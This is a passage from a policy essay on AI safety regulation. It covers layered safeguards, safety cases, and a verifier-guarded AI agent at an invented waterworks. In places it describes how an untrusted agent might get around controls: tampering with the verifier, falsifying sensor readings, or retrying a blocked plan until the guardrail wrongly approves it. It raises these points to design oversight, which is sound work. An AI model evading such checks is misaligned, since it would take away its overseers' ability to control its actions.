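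A developer can also measure the overlap by trying the same attacks on each safeguard alone and then on both together. Suppose training lets through 2% of attacks and a filter lets through 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past both. If the test shows that 1% do, the filter has halved the failures instead of cutting them twentyfold. The law should credit the developer with the measured figure. It should also require tests by people trying to beat both safeguards at once, because a skilled attacker looks for inputs that defeat both. Random inputs, like those Knight and Leveson used, would miss many of these.

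An illustrative clause might read:

> For this hazard, the developer shall use two safeguards that rely on different information or act in different ways. Each shall stop at least 95% of test attacks on its own, and together they shall stop at least 99.5%. The developer may omit the second safeguard by showing that the risk would remain acceptable without the first.

Two independent safeguards that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%. The clause allows 0.5%, so a developer's safeguards may fail together twice as often as independent ones would. The separate 95% requirement stops the developer from adding a safeguard that does almost nothing.

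The second safeguard would cost the developer money, and it would give users slower answers and more mistaken refusals. If each safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the two together could block up to 2%. Nuclear reviewers face a similar problem, because a backup system can switch on when nothing is wrong.

Small developers would find the rule hardest to afford, and many would probably buy the second safeguard from the same few suppliers. Every company could then have two different safeguards while the whole industry relied on the same pair, so the effective number of methods, counted by pairs, would be one.

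### Different safeguards at different companies

In the earlier example of ten developers, each method had a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw, and using different methods made it more likely that at least one developer would fail. The table adds the case where each developer uses two unrelated methods and fails only if both are flawed.

| What the ten developers use | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
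|---|---|---|
| The same single method | 10% | 10% |
| A different single method each | 65% | Almost zero |
| The same two methods | 1% | 1% |
| Two different methods each, none shared | About 10% | Almost zero |

The last row needs twenty unrelated methods, and nobody has that many. The figures also get worse if flaws tend to occur together. If both methods in a pair are flawed 5% of the time instead of 1%, the chance that at least one developer fails rises to 5% in the third row and about 40% in the fourth.

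The law should therefore start by requiring every company to use two different kinds of safeguard against any hazard where one failure could be catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Variety between companies matters more where the danger is that every system fails at once, for example if hospitals and banks all depended on models with the same flaw and had nothing to switch to.

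Variety across developers is also much harder to require than variety within one. A developer controls its own safeguards but not its competitors', so a duty to be different would make it responsible for their choices. A quota would require deciding which developers must give up the popular method. If the most recent entrants had to, some of them would be forced to use a worse method than their rivals.

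NIST's approach avoids this problem because a public body chooses the backup method and organises its review, while users remain free to stay with the main one. An AI regulator could do the same for safety training by paying researchers to develop and test a method based on a different principle from the one most companies use. A levy on all developers would be a fair way to pay for this, since they would all benefit from having a backup if the main method failed.

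An AI reserve would cost far more to keep ready than a spare encryption algorithm. Software designed to switch encryption algorithms can do so with an update, but a developer that changes its training method has to retrain and retest its model, which can take months. A training recipe tested in advance would shorten the delay but not remove it. Services that cannot stop for that long would need a second model, trained the other way and kept ready to run. It could be smaller and less capable than the main one, as long as it could do the essential work.

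## Judging a safety method that no standard lists

A standard can allow a new safety method without listing it, but someone still has to decide whether the method works. An assessor checks a listed method by comparing the developer's records with the standard, but nobody has written down what good records look like for an unlisted one. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and self-driving cars handle this by asking the company for a safety case.

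### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer must establish, such as that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence supports each smaller claim. The scope states when the argument holds, for example only while the model runs on the company's own servers.

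Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't help anyone make a nerve agent. The developer might argue that the model never learned the necessary chemistry, and support this with records of what it removed from the training data and tests by chemists who tried to get a working recipe. An assessor could accept this evidence and still reject the case, because a user might paste a chemistry paper into the conversation and ask the model to fill the gaps. The developer would then need to support another claim, perhaps about a filter.

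Developers can argue that an AI model is incapable of a harm, that other measures would stop the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have checked the model. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on incapability, because the other arguments lacked established methods. Developers can no longer make that argument for some hazards. OpenAI has classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, so a safety case for Astra would need a different argument for that hazard. Assessors will therefore have to judge unfamiliar kinds of evidence for the most dangerous capabilities.

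### When a safety case is better than a precise rule

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour safety cases over precise rules:

- Experts don't know which precise rules would make the activity safe enough.
- Rules are slow to change once they exist.
- Developers know much more than the regulator.
- The activity is very risky.
- The requirement covers few developers.
- Those developers can afford the work.

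They concluded that frontier AI fits this description well enough to favour safety cases, although they rated high risk as only "possible" because experts disagree about it.

The regulator's ability isn't on the list because Buhl and colleagues thought it favoured neither approach. Writing rules and judging safety cases both take skill. But a weak regulator can copy a good rule from another country, while it has to judge every safety case afresh. Buhl and colleagues do call a capable reviewer essential, because errors and wishful thinking can otherwise go unnoticed.

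Safety cases also give developers less legal certainty than rules do, and outsiders may struggle to scrutinise a long, technical and partly secret document. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest precise rules for better-understood hazards. They add that regulators could turn the best practices found in safety cases into rules for later systems of similar ability. This would save everyone work, but it could also make one company's successful method mandatory. To keep other methods in use, a regulator could require only that developers meet the objective.

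### A standard that asks for an argument

UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), a non-profit standards body, announced it as technology neutral. It requires a safety argument but no particular technology, and it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes it as explicitly non-prescriptive about safety methods.

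Much of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* consists of prompts, which are lists of things a company should consider. The third edition (2023) describes these lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a company that addresses every item may still have a bad safety case.

The standard does require some specific evidence. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), under the draft that went to a vote, a company claiming that its car perceives its surroundings well enough had to report at least how often the car missed real objects and how often it detected objects that weren't there. These rates make sense for cameras, radar or any other sensor, so requiring them hardly limits the design. An AI standard could similarly ask how often a safeguard misses a dangerous action and how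 often it blocks a harmless one.

However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves the author of the safety case to define what "safe" means. The standard requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess the engineering. A standard can thus be very open to new methods because nobody outside the company has to judge them.

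### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod in March 2005. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to identify the danger but had failed to do so.

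The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified. The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

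*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Outside consultants set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be, and they wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process more than the substance. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Civilian industry had similar problems. Witnesses at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash described bureaucratic safety cases and shallow audits.

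AI developers could make the "safe anyway" mistake too. Anthropic's risk report, for example, relies partly on experience with earlier models. An assessor should ask what the developer would have expected to see if the reassuring assumption were false.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind writers to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also recommended shorter documents that concentrate on the main hazards, and wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents of those people are the staff who investigate misuse and the customers who work with the agent every day.

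Renaming the safety case a "risk case" is probably the weakest remedy, since a company can write a complacent risk case too. Buhl and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which a third party writes a separate risk case against the developer's argument and the regulator reads both. The third party needs access to the evidence and should earn the same fee whether or not the system passes.

Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, criticised safety cases on related grounds in 2011. Wilkinson argued in reply, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, that experienced practitioners already accepted most of her recommendations and that mature regimes such as Britain's had largely adopted them. He acknowledged, however, that major accidents are so rare that the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate. Buhl and colleagues likewise found little empirical evidence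 that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### A guarantee for a waterworks

Some developers may rely on a method that ordinary AI tests barely examine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

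Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run the pumps and chlorine dosing for a town's water supply. The agent is a language model that nobody fully trusts. Every ten minutes it proposes a plan, which takes effect only if the verifier can show that the chance of unsafe water is below one in a million. Otherwise a conventional controller takes over. The example is invented. A waterworks suits the method because engineers have good equations for flow and chemistry and can define safe water fairly precisely.

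An assessor would need to see at least the following:

1. *The specification in plain language.* Water engineers must be able to spot what it leaves out. A limit on chlorine, for example, doesn't guarantee enough pressure for fire hoses.
2. *Tests of the world model.* The developer should compare its predictions with readings from the real pipes that it did not use to build the model, including readings from power cuts and burst mains.
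3. *The proofs and a way to check them.* The assessor should run a separate checking program, so that nobody has to trust the software that wrote the proofs.
4. *Evidence that the agent can't get around the verifier.* It must not be able to alter the verifier, falsify sensor readings or send commands straight to the pumps.
5. *A safe fallback.* The conventional controller must cope if the verifier rejects every plan for a week.
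6. *The total risk over time.* A small risk per plan can add up to a large one.

For the last item, a plan every ten minutes makes 52,560 plans a year. If each carries a risk of up to 1 in a million, the total risk could reach about 5% a year. To keep it below 1 in 1,000, the verifier would have to limit the risk of each plan to about 1 in 53 million. Adding the risks gives a valid upper limit even if the failures are not independent.

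The argument is weakest at the world model, because a proof does not cover dangers that the model omits. Suppose the verifier does keep the yearly risk from modeled dangers at 1 in 1,000, but the assessor sees a 2% chance that the model lacks something important, such as an unmapped pipe from a factory. If such an omission would create a 10% yearly chance of unsafe water, this doubt adds 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000, to the yearly risk. That is twice the risk from the dangers the proof covers, and a stronger proof would not reduce it.

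In 2024 Buhl and colleagues listed formal verification among several fields that were too new to be sure of. AI models have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the proof may now be the soundest part of a safety case based on formal verification. Extending the method to a general chatbot is much harder, because nobody has equations for how a conversation will affect a reader, or a mathematical definition of harm that covers every request.

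Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid part of this difficulty by learning its world model from data. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. These estimates wouldn't prove that an action is safe, though. An assessor can check whether events the system gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, but can't check its estimates this way for disasters that have never happened.

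The agent may also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that keeps varying a blocked plan could get one through after about 1,000 attempts on average. The developer would need to show what happens after repeated refusals, for example that a person investigates after the third.

### What today's evaluations would miss

Evaluations of frontier models mostly measure what a model can do and how it behaves, as the EU Code requires. An evaluator using the same approach at the waterworks would test the language model and might find that it could plan a poisoning and put it in a high risk tier. That rating would be correct but would reveal little about the waterworks, because the safety case already assumes that the model is untrustworthy. The evaluator could also overlook the pipes, sensors and equations that safety depends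 on.

Behavioural tests would still be useful if they targeted the assumptions. Testers could feed the system a faulty sensor reading or simulate a leak that the world model doesn't include, and see whether the conventional controller takes over. An evaluation template could have every developer list the assumptions behind its safety case and report what happened when someone tried to break each one. This works for a proof, a filter or human feedback, so it wouldn't favour any method.

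### A public regulator with its own experts

Under rules from April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires makers of self-driving vehicles to submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas before they can get a permit, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV will judge the substance of each safety case and may hire outside technical help. It can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

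California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants manufacturers to state which standards and methods they used, rather than prescribing one standard for all of them. Manufacturers have to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they do not have to submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but a reviewer who relies on the description could miss a bad test. Reviewers should ask for the full evidence on the few claims that matter most.

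The DMV also requires road testing, including at least 100,000 miles before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a clean record over that distance provides very little evidence about fatal crashes. The argument in the safety case has to cover the risks that this testing can't measure.

A public regulator can refuse a permit without losing a customer, but it often lacks staff. After the Nimrod Review, Britain created the independent Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 to set safety rules and audit safety cases. About two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that the regulator had never reached full staffing.

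Buhl and colleagues suggest paying reviewers more than usual government salaries and starting with a provisional body that only gives advice. At that stage, developers with unusual methods could learn what evidence the reviewers want before a launch depends on it. A sole regulator can also have a blind spot that no other body corrects, so a developer whose method it rejects should be able to appeal to different experts.

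### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who watches a developer produce its evidence can judge that evidence better than someone who only reads the final document. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

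OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators with this kind of access may see failed experiments that a company would leave out of its safety case. At the waterworks, they might learn that the verifier rejected so many plans that engineers loosened the specification. But they have less power than bank examiners, who work for authorities that can restrict a bank's business. METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a release, and both AI companies entered these arrangements voluntarily.

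METR works with both companies, which makes them easier to compare but also gives both a reason to produce the kind of evidence METR trusts. OpenAI's use of four evaluators should weaken that incentive. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability, so it is better placed than an evaluator that only tests behaviour to judge a monitor that reads a network's internal activity.

### Licensed private regulators

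Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market for regulation in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one and switch later. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invest in better ways of checking AI, which Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can develop themselves.

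As an example of the variety they hope for, they describe seven regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. If the seven have equal shares of the market, the effective number of checking methods is 1/((3/7)² + (3/7)² + (1/7)²), or about 2.6.

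The same example shows how a global market could reduce that number. Country A licenses all seven regulators, Country B rejects the juries, and Country C rejects the audits of training data. Only the three regulators that use statistical tests are licensed in all three countries, so a company that wants a single regulator has to choose one of them. Hiring a second regulator would cost more. Companies that sell worldwide will therefore tend to use the same method, even though each country has made a sensible choice.

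Private regulators that depend on fees from AI companies also have a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the FAA's poor oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. New Zealand's private building certifiers had a similar incentive. Hadfield and Clark answer that a regulator would lose its licence if it failed to achieve the required outcomes, so regulators could compete on cost but not on leniency. They add that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators might expose any that cheat.

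This answer works where the government can measure the outcome. It could count the accidents involving self-driving cars under each regulator, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out which regulator was too lenient. For the worst hazards, it would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from them.

Frontier AI may also be too small a market for private regulators to compete in. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. If each private regulator needed five clients to cover its costs, the 5 to 15 companies expected under the EU Code would support only one to three regulators.

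Those few regulators might well copy one another. A regulator whose method misses a disaster will find it easier to defend itself if its rivals used the same method, much as bank managers are safer when their banks fail together. A government could encourage variety by reserving some licences for regulators that check safety in a new way. Hadfield, who advised OpenAI, and Clark, a founder of Anthropic, disclosed these ties to the industry.

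### Who should decide, and what the law provides

The best way to judge an unlisted method is probably to divide the work. Evaluators inside the company would gather evidence, an outside critic would write the risk case, and a public panel, like the one in the illustrative AI clause, would decide. The panel could hire private specialists for methods it doesn't understand, but the developer should not be able to choose them. This would cost more than a market in which companies pick their own regulator, but it would leave the decision to people the developer can't replace for being strict.

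The law does not yet provide for this. SB 53 and the EU Code both refer to outside assessors, but neither gives them the power to approve a model. In 2025, California legislators considered a version of the market model in SB 813, which proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's original text would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The defence would have been the same whichever body granted the certificate, so companies would have had good reason to look for the most lenient one. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

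Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the division of work described here, because its evaluators would work inside AI companies but answer to the government.
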